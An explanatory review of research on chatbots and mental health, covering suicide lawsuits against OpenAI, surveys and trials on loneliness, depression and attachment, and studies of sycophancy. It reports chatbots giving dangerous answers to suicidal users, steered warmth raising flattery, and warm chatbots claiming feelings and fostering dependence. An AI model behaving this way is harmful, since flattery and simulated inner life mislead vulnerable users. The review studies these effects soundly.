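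OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use, that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give dangerous answers in between. Rottenberg's log shows that a person may not act on such recommendations. The Raines had not won a judgment by 25 October 2026, when Moen found that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

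### Later suits

More people have sued since then. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

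Eight US states sued OpenAI in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states used the same lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages. The suits should therefore not count as eight independent investigations.

The number of suits also cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, just as some would develop psychosis. If an eighth of the more than 700,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each year were users, that would be nearly 90,000 deaths. Lawyers and journalists hear about very few of these deaths, mainly those where the family found disturbing conversations. They are even less likely to hear about someone who decided to stay alive after talking to a chatbot.

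News coverage has a similar bias. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press reports from March 2026, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most common harm described. But it warns that accounts of dependence in these stories come from journalists and relatives, not clinical measurement.

Court cases could still produce evidence that researchers lack. Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other, so a company might have to hand over its safety tests, internal warnings and complete chat logs. A settlement before trial, such as the one in the Setzer case, can leave much of that material private.

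## Surveys that compare or follow users

Survey researchers start with a broad group of people, most of whom are well, rather than with people who came to harm, as case reports and lawsuits do. They check whether heavy chatbot users are worse off than the rest. They usually find small differences, which could mean that chatbots make people unhappy or that unhappy people use chatbots more.

### Daily use and depression

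In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed an online survey of 20,847 adults from April and May 2025. The participants were volunteers from commercial survey panels, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the US population. About 10% used AI at least once a day, and more than half had never used it.

Participants also completed the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each symptom is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a total of 10 or more out of 27 indicates at least moderate depression. People who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, after adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether they lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. The difference is about 0.16 SD,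 or about the same as having one symptom on several days instead of not at all.

People who used AI daily or more often had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression than less frequent users. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it. If 26% of less frequent users are depressed, 29% higher odds would mean that about 31% of daily users are, a smaller increase than 29%.

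People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users, a slightly smaller difference than for people who used it once a day. The two estimates are too imprecise to show which group scored higher, but they don't suggest that symptoms keep rising with use. The association was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among younger or older adults. But the survey included only 214 daily users under 25 and 155 aged 65 or over, so it could easily have missed a modest association in those groups.

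Personal use was linked to more symptoms, while use for work or school was not. But "personal" covered everything outside work and school, including requests for recipes and travel plans, so this is weak evidence about confiding in a chatbot. Adjusting for social media use did not change the main result. Perlis and colleagues say the data are equally consistent with AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither causing the other. They also could not rule out an influence from existing psychiatric conditions.

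### Purpose, dependence and company

Some surveys suggest that what people use AI for matters more than how often they use it. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, frequency of use was not associated with depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms than those who didn't, but the differences were slightly larger for writing and programming. Programming help seems unlikely to cause depression. Students who are struggling with their courses may have more symptoms and also need more help.

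The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that most research on adolescents also relies on one-off surveys. It describes a study of young adults in which using AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning was associated with less of both.

Questionnaires about dependence produce stronger associations than questions about frequency of use. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, a survey of medical students, found a correlation of 0.32 between dependence and depression, which means that differences in one score account for about 10% of the differences in the other. Some association is expected because dependence usually involves distress or loss of control, and people who report one kind of distress often report others.

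Surveys about AI companionship give conflicting results. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense use went with lower well-being, especially among those who mainly wanted company. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely, and the difference was larger among those with less human connection.

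Chatbots might help isolated older people and harm isolated younger ones. But the older people who manage to use a chatbot may also be healthier or have more help from their families. Even in Guangzhou, users who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier.

### Following the same people for a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Each time, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots socially, such as for companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so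 in each survey.

Researchers often analyse such data with a cross-lagged model, which uses people's answers at one wave to predict their answers at the next. In its simplest form, with waves in January and May, it consists of two equations:

loneliness in May = *a* × loneliness in January + *b* × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = *c* × chatbot use in January + *d* × loneliness in January

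The terms with *a* and *c* account for lonely people tending to stay lonely and frequent users tending to stay frequent users. The cross-lagged effects are *b* and *d*. If *b* is positive, then of two people who are equally lonely in January, the one who uses chatbots more will tend to be lonelier in May. If *d* is positive, then of two people who use chatbots equally in January, the lonelier one will tend to use them more in May.

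Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. When they used a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt, isolation predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and more use also predicted more isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

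### Why the choice of measure matters

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves. Four months of talking to a chatbot might leave someone feeling more cut off without changing their view that they have good friends. If so, the single question detected a real effect, and the broader measure changes too slowly to show it.

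A less worrying explanation is measurement error. Answers to a single question vary with mood and with how a person reads it. Someone who is consistently very lonely may choose a low number in January after a good weekend and a high number in May, so they appear to have become lonelier. If loneliness had also led them to use chatbots in January, the increase may wrongly appear in the model as an effect of the chatbot.

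A hypothetical example shows how large this error could be. Suppose people's true loneliness never changes and chatbot use has no effect on it, but the two have a correlation of 0.3 because lonely people use chatbots more. If true loneliness accounts for only 60% of the variation in answers to a question, the model will still estimate that an extra SD of chatbot use raises later loneliness by about 0.10 SD. With a better measure, where true loneliness accounts for 90% of the variation, the false effect shrinks to about 0.03 SD.

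Both explanations predict an effect on the single question and a weaker effect or none on the broader measure, so the results don't support one over the other. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is more reliable because it appeared on both measures. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. A statistically non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small loss of social connection.

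### Other studies over time

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, who ran the American depression survey, also followed people over time in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). They used target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, then analyse existing data as if it came from that trial, with statistical adjustments to make the groups comparable. The treatment in this emulated trial was using AI at least several times a week.

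The change in frequent users' depression scores was 0.18 points lower than the change in other people's, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher. An average increase of a full point, like the gap in the one-off survey, therefore looks unlikely. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the researchers think earlier associations may have come from other differences between users and non-users.

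But only 16% of the original 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, which ended in January 2025. The study also counted every kind of AI use, so most of the frequent users may have used AI for tasks such as writing emails rather than for company. Its result doesn't rule out that social use affects loneliness, or that AI use seriously harms a small number of people.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice for *AI Technology panic* and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The share who were dependent rose from 17% to 24% between the surveys. Distress led to dependence partly because distressed adolescents used AI to escape their problems or for social contact. The journal received the paper in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so much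 of the technology these adolescents used was probably quite different from today's chatbots.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* followed Chinese vocational students across survey waves. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next wave. But they were also more socially anxious, and anxious students later became lonelier. The researchers caution that socially anxious students may also be more inclined to seek support from AI.

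*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. People who were still using the app heavily at the second survey had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the app displaced human company. But all three measures come from the second survey, so people who were already seeing less of their friends may have turned to the app. Heavy users were also less likely to return for the second survey.

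### Reddit users before and after Replika

Studying what people wrote at the time avoids relying on their memories. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, collected Reddit posts from people who had mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep". They treated each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the start of use and compared the year before it with the year after.

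There were two comparison groups. One consisted of people who posted in forums about the voice assistants made by Amazon and Google, and the other of people who posted in forums about films or cute animals. The researchers matched people who had been similar in the earlier year in how often they posted, the words they used and how often they expressed distress. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 voice assistant users and 6,770 others. The team then used a method called difference-in-differences:

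effect = (change among Replika users) − (change in the comparison group)

The subtraction removes any change shared across Reddit, such as everyone becoming gloomier that year. Software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and similar problems estimated how many of each person's posts expressed these problems. The table shows the results converted to extra posts per 1,000.

| Posts expressing | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with other Reddit users |
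|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 9.5 | 6.1 |
| Depression | 18.3 | 16.7 |
| Stress | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| Anxiety | 2.8 (not significant) | 5.4 |

A second method, which compared the matched groups directly, confirmed the results for loneliness and suicidal thoughts but not all of the others. By that method, Replika users expressed significantly less anxiety than voice assistant users, but 106% more loneliness. Posts expressing loneliness were rare, however, and the gap was only 0.19 SD. It arose mostly because voice assistant users' expressions of loneliness fell, while those of Replika users barely changed.

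The posts may also reflect what people were discussing more than how they felt. Someone who joins a Replika forum has a new reason to write about loneliness, if only to explain that the app has relieved it. The researchers collected people's whole posting histories, so such posts could have raised the count. They can't tell from the software's results whether a person wrote more about loneliness because they felt lonelier or because they had found people who wanted to discuss it.

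The starting date is also uncertain, since people may use Replika for months before they post about it. Matching on the earlier year can't account for a bereavement or breakup that happened just before someone downloaded the app. The same team also interviewed 15 users of companion apps. Some said they had used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, while others said they had come to find human relationships demanding by comparison.

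### Do lonely people seek out chatbots?

There is good evidence, including from studies that followed people over time, that lonely or psychologically vulnerable people are more drawn to chatbots. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) found that lonelier people were more likely to consider chatbots easier to deal with than humans. In a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, those who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to ask chatbots for advice (The Washington Times, 2026). *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026), a survey of young adults, found that those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively.

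These findings weaken the evidence of harm from one-off surveys, but they don't rule harm out. Loneliness could lead someone to use a chatbot, which could then make them lonelier. How much this cycle matters depends on the strength of both effects. If, for example, an extra SD of loneliness led to 0.1 SD more chatbot use, and an extra SD of use led to 0.1 SD more loneliness, one full cycle would add only 0.01 SD of loneliness. The average person would hardly notice that, although the effects could be much stronger for some people.

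Following the same people over time partly answers the objection, because researchers can compare users with others who started out equally lonely. This accounts fairly well for lasting differences such as shyness, provided that the first survey measures loneliness accurately. It accounts less well for changes that happen between surveys or were already under way at the first one. For example, a man whose closest friend is gradually losing interest in him may start talking to ChatGPT in January, before he feels isolated, and feel very isolated by May. Researchers using this method would wrongly attribute his increased loneliness to the chatbot.

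Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, such as breakups and moves, that might explain their results. These events did not predict more chatbot use later, so they are unlikely to be the explanation. But a weakening friendship or the early stages of depression might not count as a major event. Random assignment would remove the influence of such changes, and Fortune reports that loneliness rose in a French trial that assigned people to have personal conversations with chatbots.

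## Randomised trials of loneliness, mood and dependence

At least eight randomised trials have tested how conversations with chatbots affect loneliness, mood or attachment. The trials compared chatbots with very different things, including strangers, journals, word games and other chatbots, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A chatbot eased loneliness in one trial, daily personal conversations increased it in another, and several trials found little or no effect.

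### A month of personal conversations

The French trial is the largest. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with a chatbot of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

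After four weeks, the group assigned to chat reported more loneliness, more depressed feelings and less satisfaction with life than the comparison group, and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov, they also spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their personal conversations with AI as more pleasant than the comparison group did, so how much people enjoy such conversations is a poor guide to whether they benefit from them.

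Participants rated how depressed they had felt the day before on a scale from 0 to 10, so the trial did not test whether chatbots cause clinical depression. The effects may also be small. Fréget and colleagues planned for 10,000 participants, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 SD. With more than 12,000, a difference of about 0.04 SD would be statistically significant, but it would only move a person from the middle of the group to above about 52% of it. The trial is therefore better evidence that the average effect was harmful than that it was large. The estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, so it probably understates the effect on people who had the conversations.

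It is less clear why loneliness rose. Fréget told Fortune that a conversation with AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person less inclined to go out or call somebody. But the comparison group had no daily task, and thinking about one's concerns every day for a month might make some people lonelier even without a chatbot. A third group that kept diaries could have tested this. Participants also used the chatbot because a survey company asked them to, and people who choose to use one when they feel low may react differently.

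### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead tested the effect of blocking access to chatbots. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 14 days in one group and for one day in the comparison group. The one-day block was meant to give both groups similar expectations and similar reasons to stay in the study.

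Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks. The result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or almost twice the estimate. This group also reported 0.18 SD more in-person contact and slightly more social support. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. In written comments at the end, some participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. Others said they had spent less time on their devices or felt more present in conversation. If asking other people these questions reduced loneliness, a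 chatbot could make someone slightly lonelier just by answering a question about a recipe that they would otherwise have asked a relative.

Two weeks after the blocking ended, the group that had gone without AI for longer was still 0.16 SD less lonely. This later result is less reliable because about 76% of that group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the other group, so the two sets of respondents may no longer have been comparable. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who had given up ChatGPT for two weeks may have wanted to believe that it helped them.

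### Strangers, journals and word games

The best-known evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from much shorter conversations. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), chatting with an AI companion for about 15 minutes relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person for the same time, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate study, conversations with a companion reduced loneliness over a week. The researchers attribute much of the benefit to people feeling heard.

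The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there in which Li and colleagues assigned each of 296 first-semester students to text another student, text a chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

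The chatbot improved students' mood immediately after a conversation, as the human partners did. It also expressed more empathy than they did, so a lack of expressed empathy doesn't explain the result. Students were more likely to express empathy themselves when texting a person. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

Another, simpler explanation is that students who texted a classmate may have gained a friend they could also see in person. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, the student pairs had briefly met face to face before they began texting, and about a third of them exchanged contact details. Comparing a chatbot with a possible new friend is fair for a university deciding how to help new students, but it is a demanding test for a chatbot. Most of the students were also not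 very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either texting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had more influence on their relationships with friends and family. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to see the chatbot that way.

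Neither trial could rule out a small effect. With roughly 100 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 SD, or somewhat less if they adjust for how lonely people were at the start. They would usually miss an effect of 0.10 SD, like the one in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

Trials that compare a chatbot with a journal or a word game can't show which of the chatbot's features matter, because the two differ in many ways. Kirk and colleagues gave everyone a version of the same chatbot and varied how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The 2,028 British adults from the AI Security Institute's survey of AI companionship took part, each having a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of those who began the conversations, 91% stayed to the end.

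The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of steps called layers. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, to the same messages. They then used these pairs to train a further list of numbers, the steering vector, that makes warm replies more likely when software adds it to the model's own numbers at a middle layer:

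new internal state = original internal state + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength. At 0, the model behaves as usual. At 1, it tells jokes, simulates emotion and expresses personal interest in the user, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but a user can often undo them by asking it to behave differently. The steered model hardly changed when simulated users made such requests. The researchers also rated 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The typical model from 2025 was about as warm as the steered model at a λ of 0.28, so the trial covered the range of warmth found in ordinary chatbots.

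The steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. In a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the researchers raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5. Some apparent effects of warmth may therefore be effects of flattery. A different three-week trial varied flattery directly.

### Enjoying it less and missing it more

Moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) produced the highest ratings for enjoyment and attachment, and the most interest in future AI companionship. The chatbot was less popular at λ = 1, perhaps because people found its claims of human experience off-putting.

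In the first session, participants found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, as enthusiasm for the warm chatbots faded and people grew to like the cold ones more. Participants rated both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

Attachment, however, grew. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This separation distress was six points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones. It rose by about two points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warm chatbots. Over the same period, participants came to feel less understood. These results fit the theory that people can keep wanting something after their liking for it fades.

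But distress rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. The rise could partly reflect sadness that the conversations were ending with the trial, rather than a bond that had been growing all month.

After a month of conversations and a last task, participants could leave at once or spend extra time, without extra pay, saying goodbye to their chatbot. About 44% chose to say goodbye. In a separate study where people had talked to the chatbot only once, the odds of doing so were about half as high. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the month of conversations may not explain the whole difference.

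### The number needed to harm

The averages could hide a smaller group whose attachment was more worrying, so Kirk and colleagues classified participants by whether their enjoyment of the chatbot and their separation distress had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45% and fell for 18%. Another 14% enjoyed the chatbot more without missing it more. The remaining 23% enjoyed it less but missed it more, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation.

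This pattern was more common with warm chatbots. The researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm, meaning how many people would have to receive the warm version for one more person to show the pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (rate with warm chatbots − rate with cold chatbots)

The estimated number needed to harm was 23, so the warm chatbots led to about four more cases in every 100 people than the cold ones. Rates of roughly 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones would fit both this number and the reported odds ratio of 1.28. The number needed to harm was 11, or about nine more cases in 100, when people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

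The word "harm" is misleading here, because participants counted as cases if their enjoyment fell and their distress rose, however slightly. Many of them may have been perfectly well. The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers tested only for an increase, and a test for a change in either direction would have put the main result right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Everyone in the comparison had a chatbot, so multiplying four in 100 by the number of ChatGPT users would not give the number of people whom ChatGPT has made dependent.

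### Well-being and topics of conversation

Warmth had no detectable effect on mental health. After four weeks, the researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. Users of warm and cold chatbots had the same average emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 SD worse to 0.05 SD better. This interval is narrow enough to make a substantial average difference unlikely, so the result is stronger evidence than a null result from a small trial. Social health was also similar in the two groups.

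People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100. But this benefit shrank over the month and did not show up in the questionnaires.

The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to spend four weeks talking about personal matters, such as their health, career or relationships, and the other half to debate British policy. Those who talked about personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who debated policy (interval 0.01 to 0.11 SD lower). The difference is too small to notice in a single person, but it is still surprising, because many people would expect talking through their problems to do more good than arguing about policy.

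The difference could mean that personal conversations did harm or that political ones did good. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The political group's emotional health was 0.09 SD better, and the personal group's was about the same. This suggests that people who talked about themselves missed out on a benefit. But the researchers didn't randomly assign participants between the two studies. The paper's confidence interval for the 0.09, from 0.08 to 0.25, also doesn't match the estimate, which suggests a misprint.

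### Belief that AI is conscious

The same trial also provides evidence of a change in beliefs about AI. When it ended, participants answered questions about how conscious AI assistants seem and whether they really are conscious, feel emotions or can suffer. Those who had used warm chatbots scored 11 points higher on whether AI seems conscious and five points higher on whether it really is. Most people in the trial still did not believe that AI is conscious. The questions concerned AI assistants in general, so participants seem to have generalised from the manner of the one chatbot they used.

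In the separate study where people talked to the chatbot once, using a warm version was not enough to make them more likely to believe, a month later, that AI is really conscious. People's view of their own chatbot changed sooner. After one week, users of warm chatbots already saw theirs as more of a friend and less of a tool, and the gap then stayed about the same.

Warm chatbots simulated feelings and claimed to have had experiences, so their users spent a month reading messages that implied AI has an inner life. The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from warm chatbots strengthening that belief and how much from cold ones, which behaved like machines, weakening it. Either way, a company that adjusts its chatbot's personality may also be influencing what its users believe about AI.

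### Voice, text and time spent

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT, which they agreed to use for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. A third typed, a third talked to a neutral voice and a third talked to a more expressive one. Within each group, some people could talk about anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

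The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use (compulsive use that interferes with a person's life). Across all groups, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so it may not have caused these changes. The researchers mention holidays and the time of year as possible causes.

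An early version of the paper reported small differences between conditions. For example, people who used voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But that analysis compared people who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Participants with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while those who typed averaged 4.4, so someone who typed for six minutes was unusually keen for their group, while someone who spoke for six minutes was typical. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice will appear to protect people from loneliness even if it has no effect.

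In every condition, participants who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for scores at the start. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned people to voice or text and to topics, but not to an amount of time. News reports often treat it as the trial's main finding about the effects of ChatGPT.

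Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on anyone, and that 200 of 1,000 participants have a breakup, an illness or another setback during the month, which makes them 0.5 SD lonelier. Half of these 200 respond by talking to ChatGPT for longer, and 80 of the other 800 also use it heavily. The setbacks then affect 100 of the 180 heavy users and 100 of the 820 lighter users. The heavy users will be about 0.22 SD lonelier on average, even though ChatGPT had no effect on them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month doesn't remove this difference, because the setbacks came later.

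Some evidence points against a strong effect of time spent with chatbots. People assigned to use voice spent up to 40% longer with ChatGPT but were not significantly worse off. This is a weak test, because the difference was less than two minutes a day and voice may have had benefits of its own. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, stopping AI use did not reduce loneliness more for people who had used it for more minutes a day, but it did for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Habits built up over months might matter more than daily minutes, but early adopters may also differ from other users in ways unrelated to ChatGPT.

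### Personalised advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether a chatbot affects people more when it has information about them. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither.

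People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but no more so when it had information about them. That information also didn't make them more willing to accept implausible suggestions from it. Memory also had little effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, though it led people to see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. Two large trials therefore give little support to the idea that memory makes people attached to chatbots. However, five days or four weeks may be too short to test this properly, because a chatbot can gather far more information about someone over two years.

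A chatbot's memory of earlier sessions may lead people to reveal more without noticing. Personal disclosures, as counted by software, rose faster when the chatbot had this memory, but participants in that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did.

The most worrying result is that, after five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people fell in the groups whose chatbot had memory or had no personal information, but not in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. They suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a form feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend.

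This explanation is speculative, and the trial had no group without a chatbot. Answering questions about difficult relationships for five days might make anyone warier of asking friends for advice. Over the five days, participants also became more likely to find it acceptable to share intimate information with chatbots and seek friendship from them, but this change might also have happened without a chatbot. The trial did not measure loneliness or depression, so it offers only indirect evidence on mental health.

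### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults | 15 minutes | A person, or videos | As much relief from loneliness as from a person, and more than from videos |
| Li and colleagues, described by UBC | 296 new students | 2 weeks | Another student, or a journal | Only texting another student reduced loneliness |
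| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant effect on social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | No significant effect of assigned condition |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder chatbots, or political topics | More attachment with warmth; emotional health 0.06 SD lower with personal topics |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Chatbot without personal information | Closeness grew equally in all groups |
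| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | One day without AI instead of 14 | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower without AI |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Usual habits | More loneliness and lower life satisfaction with daily personal conversations |

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a person's loneliness would stay at 6 out of 10 if they did nothing, but falls to 5 after a chat with a chatbot, to 5 after writing in a journal and to 4 after texting a classmate. The same chat then reduces loneliness compared with doing nothing, has the same effect as writing in a journal and helps less than texting a classmate.

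The comparison also determines whether a trial can detect lost human contact. A 15-minute experiment is too short for chatbot use to replace time with friends. In the trials by Fang and by Kirk, every group spent time with a chatbot, so any loss of human company that they all shared would not appear as a difference between groups. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games took as much time as the chatbot. Only Fréget's team and Zhao's team compared more chatbot use with less in people's ordinary lives, and in both trials more use meant more loneliness and less contact with people.

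The time spent on the conversations is unlikely to be the whole reason. If a participant in the French trial talked to a chatbot for ten minutes every day, they would have spent less than five hours on it in the month, and most of that need not have been at dinner time. More plausibly, the conversations made some people less inclined to seek company, either because they dwelt on their problems or because they had already talked about their day. The American participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, so for them the likelier reason is that they had stopped asking other people for help. The effects in the two trials were in the same direction but may have come from different processes.

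Results also depend on how long researchers wait before measuring loneliness. De Freitas and Li reported that participants felt relief straight after a conversation, and Kirk's participants felt better straight after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one. In the longer trials, this relief did not lead to a lasting benefit.

Finally, the trials recruited different people. Fréget's team asked members of the public to start a daily habit that many would not have chosen, while Zhao's team studied people who already used ChatGPT every day and were willing to give it up for a modest payment. People who depended heavily on a chatbot might have refused. Most of the trials recruited students or members of the public rather than people who were isolated or ill. Isolated people have less time with friends to lose, so a chatbot might help them even if it makes the average person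 slightly lonelier.

Researchers could settle several of these questions with a single trial if they assigned people to a chatbot, a journal, another person or their usual routine, and recruited enough isolated people to analyse separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between any two groups, they would need about 6,300 people in each group, or about 25,000 in total, before allowing for dropouts.

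## Experiments with chatbots that agree too readily

Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth, which also changed how much it flattered people. Other researchers have varied sycophancy directly. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't, then compared how the groups judged a quarrel, a political question or their own friends.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

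Sycophancy is easiest to measure when a question has a known answer, because a researcher can dispute the chatbot's answer and see whether it changes. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study that used mathematical and medical questions and found sycophancy in 58% of interactions. But that figure includes cases where the chatbot switched from a wrong answer to a right one, which is what most users would want.

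There is no answer key for whether someone was right to skip a sister's wedding. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, therefore compared chatbots with people. They sent requests for advice to 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and calculated an action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = replies endorsing the user's action / (replies endorsing it + replies rejecting it)

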